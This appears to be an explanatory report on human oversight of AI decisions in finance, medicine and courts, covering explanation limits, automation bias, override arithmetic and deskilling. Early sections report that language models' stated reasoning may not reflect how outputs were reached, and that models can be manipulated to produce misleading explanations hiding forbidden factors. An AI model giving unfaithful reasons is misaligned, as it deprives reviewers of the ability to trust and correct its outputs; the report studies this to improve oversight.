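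The most serious limitation for a reviewer is that a misleading explanation can look plausible. Research that Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite shows that people can manipulate an opaque model to produce misleading explanations. A dishonest developer could do this to hide the model's reliance on a forbidden characteristic. An institution that gets explanations only from the vendor therefore has reason to produce its own.

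Better software would solve only part of the problem, because people can follow no more than about seven rules at once, according to work cited in the paper. A complete account of how hundreds of inputs interact would be useless to an officer with 30 minutes for a file, so any explanation she can use must leave out most of the model. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues would still have supervisors allow models with limited explainability where they perform better and the firm has adequate safeguards. They would restrict the models more tightly when a bank uses them to calculate its capital.

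### When a language model gives its own reasons

Unlike a credit model, a large language model can write out reasons for its answers. An insurance adjuster might read that a claim should be denied because the policy excludes flood damage. The model generates this reason the same way it generates the recommendation, by repeatedly choosing a likely next piece of text, so the reason may not explain how the model reached the recommendation. Each choice is partly random, so a second run on the same claim can produce a different recommendation or different reasons.

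The FSB draft cites recent research showing that a language model may describe one set of steps while using another. In the draft's example, a large insurer gives claims adjusters a model whose vendor admits it doesn't fully understand how the model reaches its outputs. The insurer has the model draw on company documents to reduce the risk of invented facts, and prompts it to show its reasoning. Because that reasoning may be inaccurate, the insurer doesn't treat it as sufficient. Only some adjusters use the system at first, qualified staff oversee the output before anyone uses it, and none of it goes directly to customers. The insurer must run further tests before using the system more widely, including a test of whether the outputs stay within a certain range.

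An adjuster can still check the stated reasons as an argument. If the reasons cite a flood exclusion, she can read the policy to see whether it contains one that applies to this claim. If it does, refusal may be justified whatever happened inside the model.

A validator could test whether the exclusion influenced the recommendation by deleting the clause from a copy of the file, running each version 50 times and comparing how often the model recommends refusal. If the rate stays the same, the stated reason probably made no difference. The validator could also add something irrelevant, such as a note that a senior manager expects a refusal. If refusals then increase and the stated reasons never mention the note, the adjusters should know that the model's stated reasons can omit factors that influenced its recommendation.

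Reviewers have somewhat better evidence about AI agents, because the institution can log what they do. If a log shows that an agent opened a customer's file and then sent a payment instruction, a reviewer can judge whether those steps were acceptable. But the agent's written explanation of why it took them deserves the same caution as any other stated reasoning.

### Whether explanations help people reject wrong outputs

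To measure whether explanations help, researchers have to separate two kinds of mistake. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect AI advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. Counting only correct decisions can hide the difference. Someone who accepts all the advice of an AI that is right 95 percent of the time will score 95 percent without evaluating any of it.

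Gagan Bansal and colleagues published an influential early experiment on AI explanations in 2021. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) summarises the result: explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's advice whether it was right or wrong.

Mishra and colleagues found much the same with a current language model, GPT-5.1. They asked 240 people in Germany and Austria to judge whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable or too high. Each participant assessed 16 listings with photographs, technical details and advice from the model. Three car experts determined the right answers, and the researchers chose listings so that the model was right in 75 percent of them. Some participants saw only the model's overall verdict. Others also saw a written explanation, separate verdicts based on the photographs and on the technical details, or all of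 these.

| What participants saw | Accepted correct advice | Rejected wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 69.9% | 40.0% |
| Explanation | 74.6% | 37.7% |
| Overall verdict only | 69.8% | 41.9% |
| Separate verdicts as well | 74.7% | 35.8% |

The first two rows compare participants with and without explanations, and the last two divide the same people by whether they saw the separate verdicts. Explanations increased the share of correct decisions by about 3 percentage points, which an institution might report as a success. The gain came from accepting more good advice, which made up three quarters of all the advice. Participants with explanations were no better at rejecting bad advice. Their rejection rate was slightly lower, at 37.7 percent compared with 40.0 percent, but that difference could easily be chance.

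Participants who saw the separate verdicts rejected wrong advice less often, and the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. They took agreement between the two verdicts as confirmation, even though the researchers had made the AI equally accurate whether the verdicts agreed or not. They made no detectable use of conflicts between the verdicts. If people responded in the same way to an AI that was right only half the time, the separate verdicts would slightly reduce the number of correct decisions. For a loan officer who sees mainly borderline cases, the bank's model may be closer to that level of accuracy than it is overall.

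The researchers excluded professional dealers and paid the participants, who were ordinary car buyers, a fixed fee however well they did. An experienced underwriter who answers for her decisions might be more careful. Each participant also saw only about four wrong verdicts, so the experiment could have missed a small benefit.

A reviewer's experience with AI and the format of the explanation can also affect how often the reviewer accepts a wrong output. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), participants made a choice and then saw an AI's suggestion. When it came with a written explanation, those with no previous experience of AI switched to a wrong suggestion 73.3 percent of the time. Experienced participants switched to wrong suggestions 36.9 percent of the time and to correct ones 51.1 percent of the time, so they had some ability to tell the two apart. But when the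 explanation was a bar chart, they switched to wrong suggestions 59.0 percent of the time. Loan officers who are shown SHAP values in a chart are also reading a bar chart, though the result may not carry over to lending.

Some experiments have had better results. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) cites one in which explanations of causes helped people recognise when the AI was unreliable, and reports that people question an AI more when its visual and written explanations conflict. Mishra and colleagues cite a study in which inconsistencies within an explanation made people less likely to rely on wrong answers in particular. These results suggest that an explanation exposes an error when it contains something the reader can recognise as false or contradictory. An adjuster who knows the policy will notice a reference to a clause that doesn't exist, but is much less likely to notice a bad conclusion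 supported by true facts.

Such cases seem too rare to change the overall result. A meta-analysis that Mishra and colleagues cite found that AI advice improved people's performance on average, but that adding explanations did not improve it further. An institution therefore shouldn't count an explanation screen as a control against wrong outputs unless it has tested its own reviewers on wrong outputs and found that they do better with the screen.

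### Substitutes for an explanation

The FSB draft recommends "compensating controls" for models that are hard to explain. In its example, a retail lender's new machine-learning model did somewhat better in tests than the older non-AI model, but the lender can't tell how the new model weighs its hundreds of inputs. Before launch, the lender's consumer compliance experts examine the inputs and outputs for signs of discrimination, and the lender drops some inputs that are correlated with characteristics it may not use. The lender also sets a higher standard for the model's performance, monitors it closely and keeps the old model running for comparison. It uses after-the-fact explanations as one measure among several.

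The draft gives no figures on how many errors these measures catch. The measures serve different purposes, and only some of them help a reviewer with the file she is reviewing.

Checking the input data helps most directly. If the credit bureau has sent the file of another person with the same name, the score is worthless, and the officer can find this out without knowing anything about the model. Reviewers can similarly check a language model's output. In another of the FSB draft's examples, employees compare a model's summaries with the original documents and repeat the same query hours or days apart to see whether the answer changes. These checks take time, and an institution may be reluctant to do them if it bought the system to avoid reading the documents.

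A confidence score can show the officer which cases deserve more of her attention if it is calibrated, meaning that the stated chances match what happens. Of 100 borrowers with a predicted risk of 7 percent, for example, about seven should default. The bank can check this on past loans without examining the model's internals. But it can't know in advance which seven will default, and a model that is well calibrated for borrowers as a whole may be badly wrong about the self-employed. Repeating a query tests whether the model gives the same answer each time, but that answer may still be wrong.

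A simpler model run alongside gives the officer a second opinion. Suppose the new model puts an applicant's risk at 9 percent and the old scorecard puts it at 4. The officer knows the case is unusual but doesn't yet know which model is right. She may be able to find the reason for the difference in data that only one of the models uses. Mishra and colleagues cite research in which a second opinion that disagreed with the AI made people rely on the AI less, whether or not it was correct. The bank can reduce this risk by telling officers which model has been right more often in past disagreements. It should also tell them not to rely too much on agreement, since two models trained on the same loan records can share mistakes.

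Outcome testing compares a model's predictions with later events, and it is the best evidence of whether the institution should be using the model at all. The FSB draft says firms should preferably decide what counts as acceptable performance before they see the results, because a team that has spent a year on a model will easily accept whatever figure it gets. The outcome of a particular application comes too late to help the officer decide it. Past results show her how often the model fails and for which kinds of borrower, but she still has to work out whether this applicant is one of the borrowers it fails for.

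Limits on use reduce the harm from a wrong output, though they give a reviewer no information about the output itself. The FSB draft describes a firm that bars an AI agent from financial transactions until reviewers have tried to prompt it into exceeding its limits. The draft also suggests that better predictions may justify an opaque model in some kinds of fraud detection, while decisions with a large effect on customers, such as lending and insurance underwriting, may call for a model that people can explain.

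### Overriding without an explanation

If explanations do so little to expose errors, a reviewer might do better to ignore the model's reasoning and look at the case. *Show me the evidence* (2026) distinguishes these two approaches to over-reliance. One helps people understand the AI and its reliability through explanations or statements of confidence. The other encourages them to consider the evidence themselves.

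Wood and Rebera give an example in which the second approach is clearly enough. Security staff use an opaque system to identify threats, and it flags a man as dangerous. A staff member checks the video footage and sees that he isn't carrying a weapon. She can reject the output at once, and knowing how the system went wrong would not help her decide. The example is hypothetical, but it matches research that Mishra and colleagues cite, in which people's reliance on AI depended more on whether they could verify a claim independently than on whether they had an explanation.

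The used-car experiment shows that access to the evidence is not enough for people to reliably catch an AI's errors. Participants could examine the same photographs, technical details and asking price as the AI, but they rejected only about four in ten of its wrong verdicts. Anyone can see from the footage whether a man is holding a weapon, whereas a car's fair price is a matter of judgement, and two people can look at the same photographs and disagree. The participants also saw the AI's verdict alongside the evidence, so they may not have formed their own view first. Studies that Mishra and colleagues cite found that requiring people to think before they can accept advice reduces over-reliance, though it takes more effort.

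Wood and Rebera argue that experience can partly substitute for an explanation. They say a skilled operator gets to know a system as a handler knows an animal, and learns to sense when it is near the limits of what it can do. They offer no data for this, and experience seems more likely to help where errors show up quickly, which they seldom do in lending.

Lending is also more complicated than the security example, because a credit score is a prediction and one new fact rarely settles whether it is right. Suppose a model gives an applicant a risk of 12 percent, and the officer finds the letter showing that her income stopped for three months of parental leave. The letter is a reason to override the score only if the gap in income raised it. If the score was high because of missed payments, the letter doesn't justify lowering it. A SHAP chart might show which was the cause, subject to all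 the limits above. More directly, the officer can enter the applicant's normal income and run the model again. If the risk falls to 5 percent, the officer has good grounds to set the original score aside, but if it stays near 12 percent, overriding it requires a different reason.

An officer can override a model well without an explanation of its output if she has evidence that settles the question, or if she has relevant new evidence and can test how the model responds to it. If the vendor's software doesn't let her change an input and run the model again, she has to guess how much the new evidence should count.

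## When a human override improves the decision

Many overrides rest on weaker evidence than correcting an input and rerunning the model would provide, and some reverse correct outputs. Whether a bank gains by allowing overrides depends on how many of the model's errors its officers correct and how many new ones they introduce. In field studies, child-welfare workers in Pennsylvania caught many wrong scores that a software fault had produced, but most bail judges in a large American city did worse than the algorithm they overrode.

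### One override, step by step

The model put the risk at 12 percent for the applicant whose income stopped for three months of parental leave, so the bank's software declined her loan without any employee seeing the file. An officer will see it only if something triggers a review, in this case her complaint. Other triggers are a score in the middle band, a low confidence score from the model, or a random sample of automatic decisions. The trigger determines which errors anyone can find. Complaints never reveal a loan that the model wrongly approved. A random sample can reveal both wrong approvals and wrong refusals, but most of the files in it will contain neither.

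If the officer's screen opens with "12 percent, decline", she is likely to read the rest of the file with that answer in mind. The judges studied in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) worked from a report that combined two risk scores and a recommendation with the case details. They generally decided before the hearing, which usually lasted less than five minutes. A bank could instead show the officer the file, have her enter a provisional decision and only then reveal the score. This takes longer, but it lets the bank see how well its officers decide without the score.

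An officer who disagrees with the score may need someone's permission to change the outcome. Institutions often make overrides harder in one direction than in the other. At the child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, workers needed a manager's approval to dismiss a call that the software had flagged for mandatory investigation, but they could investigate a low-scoring call without it. Requiring approval stops some bad overrides but also discourages good ones, because asking for it is extra work.

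The record should contain the model's version and output, the data it used, the new decision, the name of the person who made it and the evidence for it. The evidence should be specific enough to be useful to a later reader, such as "Letter confirms parental leave; score with normal income 5 percent" rather than "officer's judgement". The bank also has to record when officers accept the model's output, since it can't otherwise tell how many errors they let through. Supervisors may later ask for these records.

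Finally, the information has to reach the people who own the model. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes real-time oversight, in which someone corrects single outputs, from systemic oversight, in which developers study many outputs and retrain or redesign the system. An override corrects the decision on one loan. If the log shows 40 overrides for parental leave in three months, the owners should change how the model treats gaps in income, because other applicants probably received the same bad score and never complained.

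### The condition for a net gain

Let *e* be the share of the AI's outputs that are wrong. Let *h* be the share of those errors that reviewers catch and correct, and *f* the share of correct outputs that they wrongly reverse. For every 1,000 cases, reviewers correct 1,000 × h × e decisions and spoil 1,000 × f × (1 − e). Overrides therefore increase the number of correct decisions only if

h × e > f × (1 − e)

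Suppose the AI is wrong in 50 of 1,000 cases. Reviewers who catch 60 percent of the errors fix 30 decisions. If they also reverse 5 percent of the 950 correct outputs, they spoil 47.5, and the bank ends up with 17.5 fewer correct decisions than if it had always followed the AI. If they reverse only 2 percent, they spoil 19 and the bank gains 11. The bank breaks even if they reverse just under 3.2 percent.

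Both groups of reviewers catch most of the errors and accept at least 95 percent of the correct outputs, so a manager watching either group would probably be satisfied. But only about 39 percent of the first group's overrides are right, compared with about 61 percent of the second group's. The condition requires more than half of all overrides to be right.

This version assumes only two possible decisions, so reversing a wrong one produces the right one. When there are more than two, as in medical diagnosis, a doctor who rejects a wrong answer may replace it with another wrong one. For such decisions, *h* should count only the errors that the reviewer corrects.

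### What happens as the AI improves

When an AI makes fewer errors, reviewers have fewer to catch and more correct outputs that they might wrongly change. In the table, only the AI's error rate varies. Reviewers' skill stays constant, and they catch 60 percent of errors throughout.

| AI error rate | Errors corrected per 1,000 cases | Net result if reviewers reverse 2% of correct outputs | Net result if they reverse 5% |
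|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 60 | +42 | +15 |
| 5% | 30 | +11 | −17.5 |
| 2% | 12 | −7.6 | −37 |
| 1% | 6 | −13.8 | −43.5 |

Reviewers who improve decisions overall when the AI is wrong once in 20 cases make them worse when it is wrong once in 50, even if their skill has not changed. At an error rate of 1 percent, they avoid doing net harm only if they reverse no more than about 6 of every 990 correct outputs. The table probably overstates the reviewers' value, because *h* may also fall as the AI improves. The remaining errors may be harder to recognise, and Bainbridge's point about vigilance applies more strongly when errors are rare.

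The bank could have people review only some cases, such as those in which the model's confidence is low. Suppose there are 200 of these cases and they contain 35 of the 50 errors. Reviewers who catch 60 percent of errors and reverse 5 percent of correct outputs would correct 21 decisions and wrongly reverse about 8, for a net gain of almost 13. Reviewing all 1,000 cases would instead produce a net loss of 17.5 correct decisions. At half an hour a file, reviewing fewer cases also cuts the work from 500 hours to 100. But nobody would look at the other 800 cases, which contain 15 errors, so the bank would still need to review a small random sample of them to find out whether the model's confidence is reliable.

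### When one kind of error costs more

Counting decisions gives every error equal weight. If an uncorrected AI error does harm *C* and a wrongful reversal does harm *R*, overrides reduce total harm only if h × e × C exceeds f × (1 − e) × R. The reviewers whose overrides caused a net loss of 17.5 correct decisions would still reduce total harm if an uncorrected error did more than about 1.6 times as much harm as a wrongful reversal.

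In lending, how often an override must be right to be worthwhile depends on its direction. Suppose a bank earns 600 euros on a loan that the borrower repays and loses 5,000 on one that defaults. An officer who turns refusals into approvals needs more than eight good loans to cover each bad one, so she should reverse a refusal only if she believes the applicant's risk of default is below about 11 percent. An officer who turns approvals into refusals can turn away as many as eight good borrowers for each default she prevents and still save the bank money.

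Those are the bank's costs. An applicant who can't work without a van may lose far more than 600 euros from a wrongful refusal, and the bank's accounts don't include that loss. An institution that chooses *C* and *R* is therefore also deciding whose losses count. The choice is starker for a child-welfare agency, where one error leaves a child in danger and the other sends an investigator to a family that did nothing wrong.

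### Child-welfare workers and a software fault

Institutions rarely learn how staff respond to wrong outputs, because they rarely know which outputs were wrong. Allegheny County found out by accident, through a fault in a tool it introduced in August 2016. The tool gave workers on the county's child-welfare hotline a risk score from 1 to 20 for most calls, but the software miscalculated some inputs, often recording zeros where a family had a history with public agencies. The county disclosed the fault, and De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores workers should have seen. Their data cover 11,802 calls from before and after the launch.

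Workers used the tool but did not follow it blindly. Among calls with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they sent investigators to almost 60 percent of those whose score was too low, compared with around 30 percent of the rest. The investigations supported their choices: social workers opened a case for more than half of the investigated families whose score had been too low, but for only 15 percent of the others in that range.

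Workers were less good at catching scores that were too high. They investigated 66 percent of all the calls that the software marked for mandatory investigation, and 57 percent of those it marked by mistake. They overrode the mistaken flags more often than flags overall, but still followed most of them.

These percentages can't go directly into the benefit condition. A worker may be right to dismiss a call with a correctly calculated high score, for instance because another team has just visited the family. The recalculated score is also only a prediction, and most of the miscalculations were small. The study still establishes that trained staff handling real cases responded to information the score had missed.

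De-Arteaga and colleagues think two conditions helped workers compensate for the bad scores. Workers could still open the county's records, which showed the correct history even when the software had read it as zero, and they had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. The researchers ask whether people hired afterwards would do as well, but cannot tell from their data. Although workers compensated call by call, they do not seem to have identified the fault. The researchers suggest that workers might have done so if the screen had displayed the inputs, though this might also have discouraged them from checking the original records.

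### Bail judges who overrode an algorithm

Angelova and colleagues studied a less favourable case, using data on 62 judges and 37,855 bail cases between October 2016 and March 2020. An algorithm recommended releasing or detaining each defendant. Judges could override the recommendation, and did so in 18 percent of cases. They overrode 12 percent of the recommendations to release and more than half of the recommendations to detain.

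Those overrides are hard to judge because a detained defendant can't miss a court date, just as a rejected loan applicant can't default. The court assigned cases to judges more or less at random, so lenient and strict judges saw similar defendants. The study could therefore use the outcomes of people whom lenient judges released to help estimate what would have happened to people whom strict judges detained. It then compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate, so that a judge would not look worse merely for being more lenient. A bank that assigns referred applications to officers at random could try something similar.

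Overrides raised the rate of misconduct, meaning missed court dates and new arrests, by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or about 15 percent. Ninety percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm and 10 percent did better. Nearly 70 percent overrode it no better than chance. By the study's estimates, the court would have reduced misconduct by automating the decision, and might have reduced it further by letting only the best judges override.

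The two studies differ in the kind of error people had to find. In Allegheny County, the software had misread facts that workers could look up. In the bail cases, the algorithm was working as designed, and judges who overrode it were assuming they could predict behaviour better. People seem much better placed to catch the first kind of error. Similarly, the loan officer can be fairly sure that an income was mistyped, but much less sure of a hunch that an applicant will repay.

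### Doctors given faulty advice

Experiments in medicine can measure error-catching directly, because researchers plant the errors. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. In the first ten, the suggestion was always right. In the next 40, it was wrong 12 times. The results give rough values for both *h* and *f*:

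| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the AI was right | Rated correctly when the AI was wrong | Net result per 1,000 cases, AI wrong in 30% | Net result, AI wrong in 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% | −83 | −183 |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% | −57 | −165 |
| Extensive | 82.3% | 45.5% | +13 | −145 |

The last two columns apply the benefit condition to the study's figures. Only the most experienced radiologists improve the results when the AI is wrong in 30 percent of cases, as it was in the later set. All three groups would do better to accept every suggestion from an AI that is wrong in 5 percent, if their skill stayed the same. The calculation is crude because the AI was simulated and any departure from the correct category, however small, counts as an error. But it shows how an expert can be far better than a novice at catching errors and still make a good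 system's results worse.

Training in the use of AI doesn't remove the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 randomized trial in Pakistan of 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course that covered critical evaluation of AI output. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. This group scored 73.3 percent for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9 percent for the group with sound advice, an adjusted difference of 14 points. Since the other three recommendations were sound for both groups, the loss on the faulty ones may have been about twice as large. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70 percent of each group consulted the model.

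The following year, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested a remedy in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. They gave 72 trained doctors six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors in three. Half also saw the model's accuracy on standard tests and, for each case, an accuracy rating from three other language models, shown with a red, amber or green light. Doctors with the warnings scored 7.6 points higher, though the margin of error runs from 1.4 to 13.9. The trial can't separate the effect of the general accuracy figure from that of the light. The light seems more promising, because it helps doctors focus on doubtful advice instead of making them suspicious of all of it. But if all the rating models made the same mistake as ChatGPT-5.1, the light would be green.

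Doctors can also do worse by using too little of the AI's advice. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 doctors scored 76 percent with a language model and 74 percent without it, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors who worked without it. Either the doctors didn't get equally good answers from the model, or they didn't use them.

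### The average across experiments

The judges and doctors fit a broader pattern. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone by 0.23 standard deviations.

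The outcome depended heavily on who was better to begin with. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was better, adding a person cost 0.54. One set of experiments that the researchers cite shows both results with the same design and an AI that was right 73 percent of the time:

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
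| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at telling when to trust themselves and when to trust the machine. An institution therefore has a strong reason to measure how well its staff decide alone. If staff do worse than the model, the institution should not expect them to improve the model's decisions by reviewing every one.

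These experiments mostly predate today's language models, but the pattern has persisted. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find and combine results from 420 papers on generative AI. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations, but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone, by 0.35. Only 171 of the 1,955 results allow the second comparison, and the researchers checked the agents' work only on a small scale.

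The newer analysis differs from the 2024 one on two points that matter for override. It found that people gained more from AI when it explained its outputs, while the 2024 analysis found no such effect. The gain is measured against people working alone, so it doesn't show that explanations help anyone reject a wrong output. The newer analysis also found that people and AI did better together when they divided the task. A bank, for example, could have officers verify documents and facts and let the model estimate risk. Both findings are correlations across very different experiments, and the researchers treat them as hypotheses to test.

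### What good overriders do differently

The bail study suggests that an institution can't pick out good overriders by seniority or by how often they override. The judges who beat the algorithm had about as many years of experience as the others and overrode it about as often, at similar levels of risk and for defendants who looked similar on paper. They were, however, much less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

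The better judges differed from the weaker ones in how they used information that the algorithm lacked. In a survey, the better judges attached more importance to defendants' mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while the weaker judges attached more to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also gave too much weight to details that predict little, such as an address in another state. After hearing a case in which someone had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, they became more likely to detain other, low-risk defendants, although that arrest had no bearing on their risk. Angelova and colleagues call this evidence suggestive because they could not observe the judges' reasoning.

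Other cited research fits this account. Radiologists did not make better decisions on average when they received an AI's predictions, unless they also received information about the patient's context. Managers who often overrode a hiring test's recommendations ended up with worse employees.

The mammogram study shows that expertise still matters, but it has to be expertise in the case at hand. The Allegheny workers knew how to read a family's records, and the officer with the parental leave letter has specific information that the model lacks. This suggests that a bank should require an officer who overrides the model to name a fact that the model lacked or handled incorrectly, and explain why it changes the risk. This rule would block many hunches, including a few good ones. The bank could test it by comparing the outcomes of loans approved for each kind of reason.

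Another approach limits the reviewer's choices. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) describes systems that give the reviewer a short list of answers, designed to include the right one with a known probability. In some tasks, people decide more accurately when they must choose from the list. The restriction prevents the most extreme overrides, but it also prevents some correct ones when the right answer is not on the list.

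### Workload, time pressure and blame

Much automation bias comes from the conditions of the job, though it can look like a weakness of individual reviewers, which institutions then try to fix with training. Research reviewed by De-Arteaga and colleagues links over-reliance to complex tasks and time pressure. For example, a reviewer with 40 files left and an hour to go may be able to finish only by accepting plausible answers. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports that people also defer more when an output is harder to check independently.

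A heavier workload can weaken human review even if no one changes the procedure. If the loans a bank refers for review double from 60 to 120 a day and it still has four officers, each file gets 15 minutes instead of 30. GovInsider's *If your AI risk register says 'human review', send it back* points out that more volume or fewer experienced staff changes the safeguard, while the institution's risk register still lists "human review". Warnings can add to the workload, and *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration* (Ahmed, Anni and Rony, 2026) describes how staff who receive too many alerts begin to ignore important ones.

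Blame can influence even a reviewer with plenty of time. If an officer accepts a score and the borrower defaults, she can point to the model, but if she overrode a refusal, the loss is attributed to her. The officer-by-officer analysis of overrides in the capital rules could make this worse if managers use it to punish individual bad outcomes instead of looking for patterns.

In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright compared bail cases with and without a recommendation to the judge. A lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 percent in borderline cases. Albright interprets this as a change in incentives, since a judge who follows a recommendation bears less blame if the defendant reoffends.

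More scrutiny of decision-makers does not necessarily help. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research in which holding people accountable reduced automation bias. But *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges facing a competitive election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Their behaviour returned to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct hardly changed. One possible explanation is that people check more carefully when they must justify their reasoning, but choose the more cautious option when they expect to be blamed for a bad outcome.

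*Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) warns that measures against automation bias may lead reviewers to discount accurate outputs. Suppose that, in the earlier example of an AI that is wrong in 5 percent of cases, a campaign against over-reliance raises the share of errors that reviewers catch from 60 to 80 percent, but also raises the share of correct outputs they reverse from 2 to 5 percent. Per 1,000 cases, the effect of human overrides would change from a net gain of 11 correct decisions to a net loss of 7.5.

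### Green's critique of oversight rules

Ben Green (2021) examined 41 policies that call for human oversight of government algorithms. He argued that people cannot provide the oversight these policies require, yet the policies make it easier to adopt bad algorithms.

The first claim rests on experiments like one Green ran with Yiling Chen in 2019. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes how participants decided pretrial cases with or without a risk score. The score didn't make them more accurate, and in some conditions it widened racial disparities in their decisions. Green doubts that training or better explanations will fix this, because attempts to improve oversight have had limited success.

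The second claim, about politics, is that an agency can answer critics of a questionable algorithm by promising that an official will make the final decision. The promise makes the tool seem safe without anyone having to show that it is. When it does harm, the vendor can say the tool only gave advice, the agency can say its staff were free to disagree, and the blame falls on a front-line worker who had little chance of catching the error.

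Green would therefore move the burden of proof from the worker to the institution. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and supply evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The public would then review the case through a democratic process, and the agency could go ahead only with approval.

Some replies dispute the first claim. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* describes the research as mixed and points to cases in which operators did catch errors. In Allegheny County, for example, trained staff did so while making real decisions. Such cases show that people can sometimes oversee an algorithm, but they do not help an agency that has no evidence about its own staff, which is the situation that worries Green.

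Gaube and colleagues accept that badly designed oversight creates an illusion of control, but argue that institutions can design it better. They define oversight by whether it reduces harm and divide it among different people, so that someone reviewing individual cases does not have to notice a fault that only shows up across thousands of outputs. They also separate three goals that critics and defenders often confuse. A person may take over when the AI fails, catch its errors, or work with it to do better than either would alone. In both meta-analyses, human-AI combinations on average did not achieve the third goal, although the 2024 analysis found that they did where people alone were better than the AI. An institution that only needs people to take over when the AI fails can rely on staff who usually perform worse than the AI.

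Another reply is that a right to a human hearing, such as the GDPR's, doesn't depend on whether hearings increase the overall number of correct decisions. Green's argument is compatible with this view, but not with presenting the hearing as proof that the algorithm is safe.

The replies weaken Green's claim about what people can do much more than the claim about who should have to prove it. Gaube and colleagues' framework is compatible with requiring evidence before launch. The democratic part of the proposal is harder to apply to a bank, since the public does not vote on credit models. But before a bank tells customers that a person reviews the decision, it can measure how often its officers catch planted errors and how often they reverse correct scores.

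## How people lose skills they no longer use

A bank can plant errors to test how well its officers catch mistakes today, but the same officers may do worse in a year if they rely on the model for most of their analysis. The best-known evidence that AI has this effect is a 2025 study of Polish doctors. After they started using AI on some days, they found fewer precancerous growths on days without it than they had before. The study has serious weaknesses, and a Norwegian trial published in June 2026 found no lasting loss. Research on pilots suggests that thinking skills fade sooner than manual ones, so lenders and insurers may be especially vulnerable because their work is nearly all thinking.

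### From less practice to more deference

Suppose a loan officer used to assess 15 files a day from start to finish and now sees a model's score at the top of each one. She still handles 15 files, but she now practises checking answers instead of producing them. After some months she recalls things more slowly. She used to know at a glance what rent a driver on a given wage could afford, and now she has to work it out.

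Slower recall makes her worse at detecting errors. To notice that a score of 12 percent is odd, she needs a rough figure of her own to compare it with. If that figure no longer comes to mind, 12 percent looks as reasonable as 5 percent. She is also less sure of herself when she disagrees with the model, so she defers to it more often and gets less practice.

*From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (Ehsan, McNutt and colleagues, 2026) is a year-long study of an AI system that drafts radiation treatment plans for cancer patients at a North American hospital system. Staff there described most of these steps. One dosimetrist, a specialist who designs such plans, used to prepare three or four candidate plans by hand, but now often stopped at one or two after seeing the AI's plan. A physicist said the AI's suggestions had all started to look right, "even when they're not perfect". Another said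 they sometimes doubted themselves when they disagreed with the AI.

Confidence does not always fall along with skill. In *AI as Teammate*, a paper on medical training, Tsim, Gutoreva and colleagues (2026) cite research in which people who relied more on AI became worse at detecting its errors but remained just as confident. Officers who lose a skill without noticing won't ask for training, and a manager can't identify them just by asking staff whether they are out of practice.

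### Losing a skill, never learning it, and learning it wrong

Tsim and colleagues distinguish deskilling from never-skilling, in which a person fails to acquire a skill they should have developed, and mis-skilling, in which they acquire a flawed version of the skill that looks like real learning.

Deskilling affects people who could once do the work. Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* (2026) describes a 2018 study of accountants who had used an automated accounting system that did not use AI for more than a decade. When the system was taken away, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. A bank that counts on its staff to keep lending during an outage could have the same problem.

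Never-skilling mostly affects trainees. Scientific American also reports a randomized trial in which researchers at the AI company Anthropic gave 52 software engineers a basic coding task. All could search the web and read instructions, and half were also prompted to use an AI assistant. On a quiz afterwards, the AI group averaged 50 percent and the others 67 percent. The AI group did particularly badly on questions about diagnosing errors in code, the skill a reviewer of AI output needs most. The trial measured what people learned from a single task, so it doesn't show how they would develop over several years.

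Mis-skilling is harder to notice. In an experiment that Tsim and colleagues cite, medical students who saw misleading AI explanations made less accurate diagnoses than students who saw no explanation, and their confidence was no longer related to whether they were right. The experiment shows that AI can mislead learners at the time, but not that the mistake lasts, though it plausibly could. If a credit model is too harsh on self-employed applicants, a new loan officer who learns by comparing her judgement with the model's score will become too harsh on them as well. She will agree with the model more each month, and her manager may mistake this for progress. To find the mistake, somebody has to compare her decisions with loan outcomes or with the judgement of a colleague who learned the job before the lender adopted the model.

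### The Polish colonoscopy study

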